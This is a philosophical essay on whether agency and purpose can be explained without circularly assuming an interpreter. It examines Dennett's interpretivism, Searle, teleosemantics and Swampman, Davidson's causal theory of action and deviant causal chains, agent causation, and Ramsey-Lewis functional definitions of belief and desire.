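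This version avoids the constitutive charge, as long as things that aren't yet agents can interpret. But it has strange results. If two copies of the mouse program interpreted each other, both would be agents. If we switched one off, the other would stop being an agent, even if it kept working exactly as before and interpreted a mouse instead. A bacterium would not be an agent in a world without interpreters, no matter how skilfully it found food.

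The rule also counts *c* as an agent, though *c* might be only a lectern that *a* has decided to interpret as one. To exclude lecterns, we would have to require that the interpretation predict *c*'s behavior better than simpler descriptions do. But whether it would is a fact about *c* that doesn't depend on *a* ever having interpreted it.

### Interpreting oneself

If two agents can interpret each other without a third, perhaps one agent can interpret itself. Suppose that in the original model *a* is its own only interpreter. Under the rule, *a* is then an agent if and only if *a* is an agent. This is the smallest possible circle, and it holds whether or not *a* is an agent. So self-interpretation helps only if something that isn't yet an agent can do it.

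Dennett describes a case like this in "The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity" (1992). He imagines a novel-writing machine whose latest novel begins "Call me Gilbert". The machine is inside a robot that rolls around and has a television camera for an eye. If you hit the robot with a baseball bat, somebody who looks like you soon hits Gilbert with a bat in the novel. If the robot gets shut in a cupboard, it calls for help, and when you let it out, it thanks you in a note signed "Gilbert".

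Dennett imagines a machine that writes a novel about a character called Gilbert. The machine doesn't need to understand novels to do this, and nobody inside it is Gilbert. Dennett thinks human selves are similar. The brain produces a running story about a single character, and the self is that character. It is not a part of the brain, just as a chair's centre of gravity is a point we use to describe the chair and not one of its parts. This stops the regress, because the mechanism that produces the story doesn't need a self.

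Jenann Ismael objects to this picture in "Saving the Baby" (2006). Dennett often compares people with termite colonies, which seem to build their mounds according to a plan although the colony contains no plan. Ismael thinks this comparison leaves out a person's inner model of herself and her surroundings, which helps steer what she does. She therefore looks for a position between the termite-colony view and the old idea of the self as a separate inner substance.

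When a ship's crew mark its position on a chart and steer by the chart, moving the mark changes where the ship goes. But an observer who changes her story about a termite colony has no effect on the termites. Gilbert's story could be like the chart or like the observer's story. If the novel only records what the robot has been doing, we can call Gilbert a fiction. But if the machine writes that Gilbert is running out of power, and the robot reads this and heads for its charger, the story is part of what controls the robot.

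This is feedback, like that between the heater and the room's temperature, and it is not circular. So self-interpretation can answer the constitutive charge, but it does so because the story has the right effects on the robot's behaviour. That makes this a causal account of agency, and the fact that the story is an interpretation no longer explains anything by itself. The account also excludes a bacterium, which finds sugar without telling itself any story. And it assumes that the story is about the robot. The mark on the chart is about the ship because the crew use it that way, but the robot has no crew whose use could make the story about the robot.

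## Natural selection as the source of purpose

The mark on a ship's chart is about the ship only because the crew use it that way. Philosophers call this *derived intentionality*, because the mark gets its aboutness from people who can already think about the ship. A thing has *original intentionality* if its states are about something in their own right. If the crew's thoughts were derived too, their aboutness would have to come from somewhere else, and the regress would start again.

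Natural selection might explain purpose without circularly assuming an agent. Selection has no beliefs or desires and can work without anyone interpreting it, yet it has produced eyes and hearts, which seem to be for something. If it also produced the first purposes, the first agents could have come from something that wasn't an agent.

### Searle's argument and the coin detector

John Searle contrasts two statements. "Carter believes he can win the election" reports a fact about Carter's mind. "The German sentence *Es regnet* means that it is raining" reports what German speakers mean when they use the sentence. Searle thinks talk of a thermostat's "beliefs" is also really about the people who use thermostats. This derived intentionality always depends on someone who has original intentionality, so some things must have the original kind. Searle thinks brains produce it, much as stomachs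 digest food.

Searle also argues that running a program can't produce original intentionality. In his Chinese room thought experiment, he imagines following rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. His written replies look like a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand any Chinese, so he concludes that running the right program isn't enough for understanding. Robert Wilensky replied that the whole system of man and rules might understand Chinese even if the man doesn't, just as a program can sort lists when the hardware alone can't. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and still not understand a word. Wilensky thought there would then be two systems in one head, only one of which understood Chinese. Even if Searle is right, his argument doesn't explain how brains give their states original intentionality.

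Dennett denies that anything has original intentionality in Searle's sense. His example is the coin detector in an American vending machine, which goes into a state he calls Q whenever it accepts a coin. Its makers built it to detect quarters, so Q means roughly "this is a quarter", and the machine makes a mistake if a worthless metal slug puts it into Q. Panama's quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 have the same size, weight and metal as American quarters. If someone ships the machine to Panama and a soft-drink firm there chooses it for its ability to detect balboas, Q means "this is a quarter-balboa" and an American quarter counts as a slug, even though nothing inside the machine has changed. If the machine reached Panama by accident and nobody had yet found a use for it, Dennett thinks its first Q there would mean nothing.

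Searle could accept all of this, because the detector is an artefact. Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, says he deliberately chose a device so simple that nobody would expect a deeper fact about which of its responses were errors. He then challenges his opponents to say what makes people different. Suppose Jones is unknowingly taken to a planet whose animals look just like horses but belong to another species. He sees one and thinks "horse". Does he wrongly believe it is a horse, or rightly believe it is one of the local animals? Searle's side thinks there must be an answer, even if nobody can discover it, while Dennett thinks there may be none.

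Dennett also imagines that you want to see the year 2401, so you have yourself put into hibernation inside a giant robot. The robot has to find energy and avoid danger for four centuries. It makes its own plans, forms alliances with other robots, and may take up projects that you would have hated. If artefacts have only derived intentionality, its plans are about things only because you built it to protect you. But Richard Dawkins described animals, including humans, as "survival machines" that evolved to preserve their genes. By the same reasoning, our intentionality is derived from natural selection. Dennett concludes that if anything has original intentionality, it is natural selection, which doesn't represent anything.

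This argument depends on what "derived" means. A key gets its shape from a locksmith, but it would open the door just as well if she had cut it that way by accident. A written word, however, has no meaning apart from how people use it. Searle can agree that evolution gave us our minds as a locksmith gives a key its shape, but deny that our thoughts borrow their meaning as words do. To answer him, Dennett needs to show that selection determines what our thoughts are about, as the Panamanian firm determines what Q means.

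### Functions as facts about history

Ruth Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) argues that a thing's function depends on its history rather than on what it can do now. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. Hearts exist today partly because earlier hearts pumped blood, and the noise made no such contribution. On this view, a malformed heart that has never pumped can still have the function of pumping, because the relevant history is that of earlier hearts.

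Suppose one bacterium in a thousand swims up sugar gradients, and that each generation these swimmers leave 10% more descendants than the others. After a hundred generations, the ratio of swimmers to non-swimmers has grown by a factor of 1.1<sup>100</sup>, or about 13,800, and about 93% of the bacteria are swimmers. If the swimmers also happen to be slightly darker, the population has become darker too, but a dark bacterium that couldn't find sugar would have left no extra descendants. In Elliott Sober's terms, there was selection *of* dark bacteria, but selection *for* finding sugar. So the function of the swimming is to find sugar, and the colour has no function. This explanation refers only to which bacteria left more descendants and why, so it doesn't need an interpreter.

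According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, some philosophers hold that what a mental representation is about depends at least partly on functions like these. David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* gives the example of vervet monkeys, which have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. The monkeys run into the trees when they hear the leopard call, look up when they hear the eagle call, and look down when they hear the snake call. Each call is true when the response to it would help the monkeys survive. If a monkey gives the eagle call because of a falling branch, the call is false, even if no human has ever studied these monkeys.

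People can also think about things their ancestors never met, such as e-mail. Millikan explains this by proposing that a mechanism can pass a function on to whatever it produces. A chameleon's colouring system has the function of matching its skin to its surroundings, so if the chameleon sits on a rug with a pattern that no chameleon has seen before, its new colouring has the function of matching that rug. Roloff argues in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that every theory that bases functions on selection needs derived functions of this kind.

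Fred Dretske also wanted functions that don't depend on anybody's purposes, but he looked for them in learning. A doorbell's ring normally indicates that someone is pressing the button. When a short circuit causes the ring, it doesn't indicate this, though it is still supposed to. People gave the doorbell this function, so it can't explain where people's purposes came from. Dretske thought that an animal's internal states could acquire functions without anyone assigning them, as the animal learned to use those states to guide its behaviour.

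Jerry Fodor objected that mistakes are possible only once learning has fixed what a state means, and that there is no clear moment when this happens. Dennett added that if trial and error within one animal's life can give a state its function, trial and error over many generations should do so too. Dretske was willing to deny that innate beliefs exist, but innate goal-directed behaviour is harder to dismiss. A newly hatched cuckoo, for example, pushes the other eggs out of the nest before it has had a chance to learn anything.

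### The frog's mistake

If someone tosses a small lead pellet past a frog, the frog will catch and swallow it. Whether the frog has made a mistake depends on what the signal from its eye means, and three possible meanings give different answers.

| What the frog catches | "Fly" | "Food" | "Small dark moving thing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A healthy fly | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| An edible beetle | Mistaken | Correct | Correct |
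| A poisonous fly | Correct | Mistaken | Correct |
| A lead pellet | Mistaken | Mistaken | Correct |

Most of the small dark things that flew past the frog's ancestors were nutritious flies, so all three descriptions fit the history that shaped the signal. Millikan's approach favours "food", because a catch helped those ancestors only when it was nourishing. Another approach favours "small dark moving thing", because that is what the frog's eye can detect. PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* calls this kind of indeterminacy the main objection to such theories.

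Dennett thinks we shouldn't always choose the most cautious description. Many animals have a mechanism that responds to left-right symmetry. Valentino Braitenberg pointed out that, before there were buildings, almost the only things that looked symmetrical in this way were other animals facing the viewer. If we say only that the mechanism detects symmetry, we leave out its use, which is to warn an animal that something is looking at it. But Dennett doesn't think history always determines which description is right. As with the two interpretations of Ella, there may be no fact of the matter.

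This is a serious problem for a theory of exactly what animals think, but it matters less for a theory of agency, because the frog is trying to catch something under all three descriptions. On Hutto and Satne's view, a frog doesn't represent the fly *as* anything, so it doesn't need a determinate thought to act.

### Swampman

Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, assembles an exact molecular duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, goes to Davidson's house and greets Davidson's friends. On selection-based theories, Swampman's heart has no function and his thoughts aren't about anything, because he has no history of evolution or learning. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey of philosophers, which found that this case was the main thing keeping them from accepting such theories.

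Dennett's own criterion, however, implies that Swampman has beliefs as soon as he exists, because he is just as predictable from the intentional stance as Davidson. Dennett can accept this, since he also thinks that what a thing can do now is often a better guide to its function than its past. But if he does, Swampman's agency doesn't depend on history.

Millikan can reply that her definition is a theoretical one, like chemists' definition of water as H₂O, and isn't meant to capture everything we would ordinarily say. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but had a different structure wouldn't show that the chemists were wrong. This is a good defence of her account of "function", but it is less convincing for "agent". If Swampman walks down to the beach and buys an ice cream, it is hard to believe that these are merely things that happen to him.

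Real organisms raise a milder version of the problem. Sober considers the first stegosaurus with fins on its back that helped keep it cool. If the fins came from a new mutation, selection hadn't yet favoured them for cooling, so he is inclined to say that they were an adaptation only in later animals. By the same reasoning, the first bacterium to swim up a sugar gradient wasn't swimming to find sugar, but its descendants that did the same thing were.

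Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, proposes a compromise in which a structure need only continue to exist because of what it does in order to have a function. Swampman's heart, for example, helps to preserve itself by keeping him alive. His states can therefore soon come to be about things without millions of years of evolution. This brings the historical account of function close to accounts based on how an organism maintains itself in the present.

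### Fodor and Lepore's dilemma

Millikan and Dretske use natural selection to explain purposes without appealing to an interpreter. Dennett wants selection to support interpretivism, which is much harder. Fodor and Lepore argue in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?* that selection can't support interpretivism.

Fodor and Lepore doubt Dennett's claim that natural selection favours creatures with mostly true beliefs. Sheep evolved and are stupid, but it doesn't follow that selection favoured them for being stupid. Even if selection did favour our ancestors for having true beliefs, this would be a fact about the past, and it could be true only if our ancestors really had beliefs, so an interpreter would have nothing to add.

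Dennett could answer that functions themselves depend on interpretation. He often says that we learn what an organ is for by asking what "Mother Nature" had in mind, which means taking the intentional stance towards natural selection. Our beliefs would then depend on interpretation because our functions do. Fodor and Lepore leave open whether this is circular.

The account is circular if interpretation is supposed to *create* the functions. Selection would get its purposes from human interpreters, who would get their own purposes from selection. It would also be hard to explain how hearts had a function before anyone existed to interpret them. As with Kriegel's regress, appealing to a merely possible interpreter wouldn't help.

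If the interpretation doesn't create the functions, it seems to add nothing. Fodor and Lepore compare it to a fairy tale about a forest. Trees stop the soil from washing away, and someone might explain this by saying that Father Erosion wants to take the soil and the Tree Fairy wants to stop him. Ecologists don't need this story if they are already entitled to say that the trees are *for* protecting the soil, and it can't entitle them to say so if they aren't.

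They add that interpretation can't give a history to something that doesn't exist. Nobody can make it true that unicorns' horns evolved for fighting, since there were no unicorns. They think the same is true of beliefs if, strictly speaking, there are none, as Dennett suggested in a passage they quote. This point has less force against the "mild realism" of "Real Patterns", which allows that beliefs exist.

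Dennett's 1993 article defends his talk of Mother Nature against another critic, Ringen, who thinks we can make sense of selection *for* an effect without it. Dennett answers that biologists find it hard in practice to work out which effects selection favoured, and that they overcome this by assuming good design. He sees no sharp contrast between natural selection and human designers, since some engineers just adopt whatever solution occurs to them. He also warns that assuming good design doesn't guarantee a correct prediction. For example, we can work out how snails could best respond to a parasite that castrates them, but they may never evolve that response, and the parasite may wipe out both the snails and itself.

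This shows at most that biologists need the intentional stance to *discover* functions. The swimming bacteria would have spread in the same way if nobody had thought of them as well designed. *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances* (von Bülow, 2014) also argues that we don't need the intentional stance to understand selection. To predict a chess player we need to know what she believes, because she may have overlooked a threat, but Mother Nature's "beliefs" explain nothing, since she simply does what she "desires". Von Bülow agrees with Dennett that looking only at the physics would miss real patterns in evolution, but he thinks a simpler stance would be enough to see them.

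Dennett would do better to accept that the history is fact but deny that it settles everything. The frog's ancestors stayed alive by catching what they did, and that doesn't depend on an interpreter. But it leaves us some choice about whether to say that the frog is after flies or food, so some interpretation remains, even though it doesn't create the frog's purpose.

Fodor and Lepore would probably say that this is too little to make interpretivism interesting. They grant that talk about mountains also involves some interpretation, because it isn't clear where a mountain ends and a valley begins. But nobody thinks mountains exist only because we can talk about them. If purposes are like mountains, interpreters help draw their boundaries but don't explain why purposes exist.

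### Reasons without a reasoner

Dennett uses the term *free-floating rationales* for reasons in nature that exist even if nobody has thought of them. A cuckoo chick pushes the other eggs out of the nest because it will then get more food from its adoptive parents. The chick doesn't know this, and natural selection has no mind, but the reason existed long before any biologist worked it out.

Dennett's *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"* takes its title from a critic who complained in 1868 that, on Darwin's theory, something could make a perfect machine without knowing how to make it. Dennett thinks the critic fully understood the theory and was wrong only to find it absurd. He compares Darwin's idea with Alan Turing's discovery that a machine can do arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is. On this view, reasons existed long before any creature could understand them.

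Whether this answers Fodor and Lepore depends on what a reason is. A reason could just be a certain kind of cause. Cuckoo chicks push out eggs because doing so helped earlier cuckoos to reproduce, whereas a river bends because of how water wears away its banks, with no such history of reproduction. If this kind of cause is all Dennett means by a reason, free-floating rationales exist whether or not anyone interprets them, and they can explain without circularity how purposes began. But then he agrees with Millikan about where purposes come from.

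A reason can also be something that *justifies* an action, as the rain justifies taking an umbrella if you want to stay dry. Pushing out the eggs would help the chick survive by getting it more food, but this justifies the action only if the chick's survival is worth pursuing, for the chick or for somebody else. Selection explains why chicks behave as though their survival were worth pursuing, but it doesn't show that it is. Dennett's rules about what a creature *ought* to want take the value of survival for granted, so he would need a further argument to derive them from selection alone.

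### From functions to agents

Selection can therefore break the constitutive circle. The first things with purposes could have acquired them through selection among ancestors that had none, without anyone interpreting them. The account can also avoid a definitional circle if we explain selection by causes and descendants, as we did with the bacteria, rather than by what Mother Nature wants.

Explaining purpose by natural selection leaves a circle in the evidence, though a fairly harmless one. We seldom have a full record of how a trait evolved, so we often start by guessing what it is for. The panda's "thumb", which Stephen Jay Gould made famous, is an enlarged wrist bone, and anyone who watches a panda strip bamboo can see what the thumb does for it without looking at fossils. We can then use the guess to decide which of the panda's ancestors to study, and use what we know about those ancestors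 to check the guess. We may have to go back and forth several times, as the clustering programs do.

The purposes that selection supplies also depend less on perspective than Dennett suggests. Whether a trait has a function doesn't depend on an observer, although how we should describe it sometimes may.

Having a function doesn't make something an agent. A heart's function is to pump blood, but nobody thinks a heart is an agent. Desmond and Huneman describe a view on which an organism is a collection of traits with functions, and its behaviour is purposive "in name only". Even if that view goes too far, selection gives functions to hearts, thorns and whole bacteria. If only the bacterium is an agent, that must be partly because of how it works, for example how it uses what it detects to control what it does.

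## Causal accounts and definition by functional role

Causal accounts of agency are based on what happens in an animal when it moves, while explanations by natural selection are based on what its ancestors did. On the best-known version, a woman's walk to the beach counts as something she does because her beliefs and desires cause her legs to move. When a wave moves a pebble, no belief or desire of the pebble's is among the causes.

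*Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson 2001) reprints the two papers that this version is based on. "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) explains what it takes to act for a reason, and "Agency" (1971) uses that explanation to identify which events are actions.

### Reasons as causes

According to Davidson, anyone who acts for a reason has a *pro attitude* towards actions of a certain kind and believes that what she is doing is of that kind. Pro attitudes include desires, but also moral principles, tastes and passing urges. A man might want all his life to drink a can of paint, and finally do it without ever thinking it worth doing. Davidson calls the attitude and the belief together the *primary reason* for the action, and claims that this reason causes the action.

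Many philosophers at the time thought that reasons make sense of an action without causing it. Davidson objected that someone can have a reason for doing something, and do it, but not for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives the example of Larry, who wants a haircut and a bottle of cream soda and goes to Gus the barber, believing he can get both there. Both desires make sense of his trip. If he went only for the haircut, Davidson can say that the desire for a haircut caused him to go and the desire for soda didn't. His opponents need another way to draw the distinction. Some point out that Larry would have gone even if Gus had run out of soda, but not if Gus had stopped cutting hair, and hold that this is true because of Larry's goal rather than any cause.

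A. I. Melden argued that reasons can't be causes because a cause must be logically separate from its effect. Raising your arm counts as intentionally signalling a turn only if you want to signal, so on his view the desire isn't separate from the action. But a burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, and the sun and the burn are still separate things. In both cases, the logical connection is only between our descriptions of the cause and the effect.

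Another objection is that people would be helpless if their actions were caused. If I caused my action, something must have caused me to cause it, and so on forever. If something else caused it, I am its victim. Davidson replies that "some causes have no agents". Noticing that his turn is coming up causes a driver to signal, because he wants to arrive safely. He doesn't have to make himself notice first, and nobody else has to make him do it. This matters for the constitutive circle because the explanation of an agent's action ends in states and events that aren't agents.

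### From actions to agents

In "Agency", Davidson considers three ways of spilling coffee. You might spill it on purpose, you might mean to spill what is in your cup but wrongly think it is tea, or somebody might jiggle your hand. The spilling is your action in the first two cases but not the third. In the second case, the spilling is intentional under the description "spilling what is in the cup", and Davidson holds that one such description is enough to make you the agent.

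Davidson also argues that our only actions are bodily movements, though he counts standing still as a movement and sets aside mental acts such as deciding. Suppose a queen kills a king by pouring poison into his ear. Once she has moved her hand, she has nothing left to do, even if he takes an hour to die. Davidson writes, "We never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature." This makes the problem smaller, because if we can explain what makes a movement intentional, we can describe the action further by mentioning its effects.

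If we combine the two papers, an agent is something whose beliefs and desires sometimes cause its movements and make sense of them. This explanation doesn't contain the word "agent". But Davidson was not satisfied with it. He thought intention was even more obscure than agency, and later wrote that the request for an analysis of agency had gone unanswered. He also found a counterexample to the simple causal account of intention.

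### The climber who lets go

A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. This thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His belief and desire caused the movement, and they would have been a reason for it, but the movement happened to him and was not intentional.

Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*. A different kind of deviance can occur after an action has begun. Davidson describes a man who shoots at his victim and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man fired on purpose but didn't kill on purpose, because he had planned to kill the victim with the bullet. Alfred Mele and Paul Moser therefore require that an intended result come about roughly as the agent planned. This doesn't help with the climber, because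 the deviance in his case occurs between his mental state and the movement of his hand.

The causal account therefore has to require that beliefs and desires cause a movement *in the right way*. If the right way means "under the agent's control", the account uses agency to explain agency. Davidson despaired of spelling out the right way in any other terms, but many philosophers have tried.

Mele suggests that an intention to let go must be the immediate cause of the letting go, whereas the climber's nervousness comes between the two. But something always comes between an intention and a movement, including nerve signals and muscle contractions. We still need to explain why nervousness is an interruption and these are not. Davidson points out that it doesn't help to add that the climber must come to want to loosen his grip, because that desire might unnerve him too.

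Brewer points out that although the climber's belief and desire give him a reason to let go, that fact is irrelevant to what they cause. An equally frightening thought that gave him no such reason, for example that the rope was about to snap, could have loosened his grip in the same way.

Some proposals make the reason relevant by requiring the movement to be sensitive to circumstances. A climber who meant to let go would have opened his hand wider if the rope had been sticky, and would have changed what he did if he had realised that a safety latch fastened the rope to his hips. If his hand slips because he is nervous, it makes no such adjustments. We can describe this kind of sensitivity without mentioning an agent, just as we can describe how a heater responds to the temperature of a room.

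Christopher Peacocke raised a difficulty for this idea. In his example, a neurophysiologist reads a man's intentions from his brain and stimulates his nerves to produce exactly the movements he intends. The man's arm responds to his intentions as well as anyone's, but it is doubtful that he moves it, since the scientist decides each time whether to co-operate. Requiring that no other *agent* be part of the causal chain would exclude the case, but the definition would then use the word it is meant to explain. It would be better to require that no other system's beliefs and desires settle whether the movement happens. A machine that passed on the man's intentions automatically would then threaten his agency no more than an artificial nerve would.

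### Guidance

Harry Frankfurt disagreed with Davidson. He argued that a movement is an action because the agent is guiding it while it happens, not because of what happened before it. When a car coasts downhill at the right speed and in the right direction, the driver may do nothing, but she is still guiding the car because she is ready to brake or steer if it starts to go wrong.

Frankfurt also wanted an account that covers simpler animals. A spider walking across its web differs from one whose legs somebody else is moving, and this seems to be the same difference as that between a person who raises her arm and one whose arm someone lifts. If spiders have no intentions, intentions can't explain the difference. *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* presents this as an objection to Davidson, but also questions whether we can be sure that spiders have no intentions.

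Guidance alone isn't enough for action. When the light fades, a mechanism in your eyes widens your pupils and adjusts them as needed, but widening your pupils isn't something *you* do. Frankfurt answers that a movement is an action only if we can identify the agent with the mechanism that guides it. This threatens to be circular, because we then need to know which mechanisms count as the agent. Kieran Setiya avoids the problem by holding that, in a simple action, the agent's desire to do something both causes her behaviour and continues to guide it. But if agency requires such a desire, a spider without desires no longer counts as an agent.

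Other philosophers draw on psychology to suggest that deviant cases involve a lack of attention, or a fault in the fine-grained intentions that direct the muscles. Torbjörn Tännsjö argues in *On deviant causal chains* that we don't need a general criterion, since each type of action has its own standards for the right kind of causal chain. A climber needs control over his hands to let go of a rope intentionally, but someone can kick a ball intentionally without controlling every movement of his leg.

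The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no agreed solution, and notes that rival theories may face similar problems. But these attempts do describe how a state can control a movement without assuming an agent that is already doing the controlling. It is harder to say when the control belongs to the whole agent rather than just to a part of it, such as the mechanism in the eye.

### Has the agent disappeared?

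David Velleman thinks the standard account leaves out the agent. In his example, someone meets an old friend to settle a small disagreement, but says such hurtful things that the friendship ends. He realises afterwards that he had long wanted to end it, and that this desire had led him to say those things. He may feel that his resentment was speaking, not he himself. Velleman argues that because people can disown the desires that move them, an account in which desires cause intentions and intentions cause movements doesn't yet include a person who does anything.

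Velleman looks for a part of the mind that a person could not disown, and settles on the desire to act in accordance with reasons. He says the agent takes part when this desire reinforces the stronger reasons. Mele objects that a desire can't be an agent, because agents deliberate and decide, and desires do neither. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also thinks that the man in a case like this does take part, but defectively, so the standard account reduces the agent's role without eliminating it.

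*Agency and Alienation* rejects the search for an agent "amid the workings of the mind" and proposes that we instead recognise an agent's place in the world she inhabits. That may describe a person's life better, but it doesn't explain what makes her an agent.

Velleman's complaint that the causal account leaves out the agent seems less serious because the account is meant to explain what makes something an agent. Such an explanation shouldn't include an agent among its parts, just as the explanation of the truck drivers' strike didn't include another strike. The complaint matters only if the account omits something that agents do, such as weighing one desire against another, in which case we should add whatever does the weighing.

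### Agents as causes

Some philosophers respond that the agent herself must be a cause, which they call *agent causation*. According to Roderick Chisholm, when a woman raises her arm, the cause is the woman herself, not just some event or state in her. On this view, the climber didn't act, because his thoughts caused his hand to open but he himself didn't.

Davidson raises a dilemma for agent causation. Suppose a woman points her finger, and does not do this by performing any other action first. If her causing the pointing is an action separate from the pointing itself, then pointing was not the first thing she did. If it is a separate event but not an action, we have explained agency by a mysterious kind of causing that isn't a doing. If it isn't separate, "she caused her action" means no more than "she was its agent". When we say that a brick broke a window, we can add that the brick's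 *movement* caused the window to break, and look for laws about movements and glass. We can't explain agent causation further in this way.

C. D. Broad raised a problem about timing. If the woman has existed for forty years, her existence can't explain why the pointing happens at noon rather than at ten o'clock. If something about her changed at noon, that change looks like the cause.

In *Agents and Their Actions*, Maria Alvarez and John Hyman avoid part of the dilemma by denying that agents cause their own actions. They also deny that actions are events, or that an agent causing something is just one event causing another. But they accept that some agents are inanimate. If acid is an agent when it corrodes metal, causing something can't distinguish a woman who walks from a pebble that the sea carries.

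None of this proves that agent causation is impossible, and the view isn't circular. Its drawback is that it treats the power to act as basic. If we ask why a woman has this power and a pebble doesn't, either there is no answer or the answer involves her brain, her desires or the way she works, which is the kind of explanation Chisholm wanted to avoid.

### Davidson's causes and his interpreters

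Davidson was also an interpretivist, which creates a problem for his causal account. He held that when we ascribe beliefs and desires to someone, we have to fit them into a largely rational pattern. If a state is a belief only because an interpreter would fit it into such a pattern, his account of agency also depends on an interpreter. His later work on triangulation requires that interpreter to actually exist.

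Davidson could reply that the causing doesn't depend on anyone. Suppose a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's newspaper causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's. Then the event on page 5 caused the event on page 13, though no scientist would look for a law about page numbers. Davidson thinks the same is true of reasons and actions. They are physical events that cause one another in accordance with physical laws, and "belief" and "desire" are among the ways we can describe them.

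This reply shows that the hand would still have moved if nobody had interpreted its owner. But on Davidson's account, a movement is an action only if a belief and a desire caused it. If the causes are a belief and a desire because someone interprets the person as having them, then the movement is an action partly because of that interpretation, and the regress of interpreters returns. To avoid the regress, a causal theorist needs to explain what makes a state a belief or a desire without mentioning an interpreter.

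### Defining belief and desire together

*Functionalism* is the view that a state is a belief or a desire because of the role it plays, meaning what causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other states. Similarly, a mousetrap is anything that catches mice, whether it is made of wood or steel.

A functionalist seems to face the same definitional circle as Slors, who couldn't say what John's belief about Amsterdam would lead him to do without mentioning John's desire to tell the truth.

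Frank Ramsey showed in 1929 how to state a scientific theory without its special terms, and David Lewis used Ramsey's idea to define mental terms in the early 1970s. Lewis compares the method to a detective's story. The detective says that X, Y and Z plotted a murder together, and describes what each did to the victim and to the other two. If exactly three people fit the story, we can work out who X, Y and Z are, even though the detective introduced them only by their relations to the victim and to one another.

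In this method, we first write everything our theory says about belief, desire and behaviour as one long sentence. We then replace each mental term with a variable, using the same variable each time the term appears, and put "there are states such that" at the front. Finally, we define each mental term as the name of whichever state fills its place.

For a simple example, take a thermostat with a dial marked "summer" and "winter". Suppose our whole theory of its mind is this:

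*Cold air makes it believe that it is cold, and warm air ends that belief. Setting the dial to winter makes it want warmth, and setting it to summer ends that desire. The belief and the desire together cause the heating to come on, and without both of them the heating is off.*

We replace the belief with *x* and the desire with *y*:

*There are states x and y such that cold air puts the thermostat into x and warm air takes it out; the winter setting puts it into y and the summer setting takes it out; and x and y together cause the heating to come on, which is otherwise off.*

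This is called the *Ramsey sentence* of the theory. To find out whether it is true, we open the thermostat. Inside are a metal strip that bends when the air is cold and a catch that drops when the dial is on winter. Current reaches the heating only when the strip is bent and the catch is down. We can try each of them in each role:

| State tried as *x* | State tried as *y* | Cold air causes *x* | Winter setting causes *y* | Together they turn on the heating |
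|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bent strip | Lowered catch | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lowered catch | Bent strip | No | No | Yes |

Only the first row fits, so according to this small theory, the thermostat's belief that it is cold is the bent strip, and its desire for warmth is the lowered catch. The definitions mention air, a dial, heating and causes, but not belief or desire, so they aren't circular.

If the theory contained only the clause about turning on the heating, both rows would fit it, and we couldn't tell the belief from the desire. The other clauses distinguish the two states by connecting them to different things outside the thermostat.

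We also have to check the remaining words. If a theory of human beings said that people believe what they *see* and then *act*, we would have to replace those words too, either with variables or with descriptions of the light that reaches people's eyes and the movements their bodies make. John's desire to tell the truth is no longer an obstacle, because it has its own variable.

We can now define an agent as something with states that fill the roles of belief and desire and that sometimes cause its movements in the way the theory describes. This account doesn't require an interpreter, so it also avoids the constitutive circle.

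The method also helps with the climber. A theorist may use the word "control" in her theory as long as she describes what control does, for example that it keeps comparing a movement with its goal and correcting the difference. She can then replace "control" with a variable, as she does with the other terms she is defining. But this works only if her description is detailed enough. If she wrote only that actions are movements under control, the nervousness that opened the climber's hand could fill the role.

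Davidson would doubt that anyone could complete such a theory. He pointed out that desires also affect feelings, and lead to actions they give no reason for. He also denied that strict laws connect the mental with the physical. Lewis can include those other effects in the sentence, and he doesn't need strict laws, because he builds his theory from everyday platitudes about the mind and requires only that the states fit most of them.

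### What else satisfies the sentence?

The simplest problem is that our thermostat satisfies its sentence. By that theory, the thermostat has a belief and a desire that cause it to turn on the heating, so it is an agent.

A functionalist will answer that the theory was much too small. A real theory of belief would include perception, memory, inference and conflicts between desires, and no thermostat has states that do all that. But it is unclear how much the theory should include. Spiders and intelligent Martians may fail to satisfy it if it contains everything we know about how humans think. If we leave out whatever is peculiar to humans, simpler and simpler machines will satisfy it. Ned Block called the first fault *chauvinism* and the second *liberalism*, and doubted that functionalists could avoid both.

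Block also imagined a billion people with two-way radios, each doing the job of one part of a brain, who together control an artificial body. If they passed signals in the right pattern, the whole arrangement would satisfy even a very detailed sentence. Many people find it hard to accept that there would then be another thinker besides the billion. A functionalist can accept it, since brain cells don't look like promising material for a thinker either, but then she can't claim that her theory simply records our ordinary judgements.

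A more general problem is what counts as a state. Block's other machine, which looks up its replies in a list of conversations, seems to have no beliefs by the functionalist's standard. When a woman learns that the bakery has closed, one change in her affects what she will say and do in many situations. The machine has a separate entry for each conversation, and nothing in it plays this role. But a critic could define a single state as "being at any of the entries that come after someone has mentioned that the bakery is closed", and that state would affect all the relevant replies.

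In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that with enough freedom of this kind, we can find any pattern of states in anything. Suppose a thermostat's heating is on for one minute, off for two, and then on again. A rock on a windowsill also changes slightly from minute to minute, as its atoms move and it warms in the sun. Call its exact physical conditions in the four minutes *r*₁, *r*₂, *r*₃ and *r*₄. If we count the rock as "on" in *r*₁ or *r*₄ and "off" in *r*₂ or *r*₃, it has gone through the same sequence of states as the heating. There are 2<sup>4</sup>, or sixteen, possible sequences of this length, and we can group the rock's conditions to match any of them. A human brain has far more states, but the method is the same.

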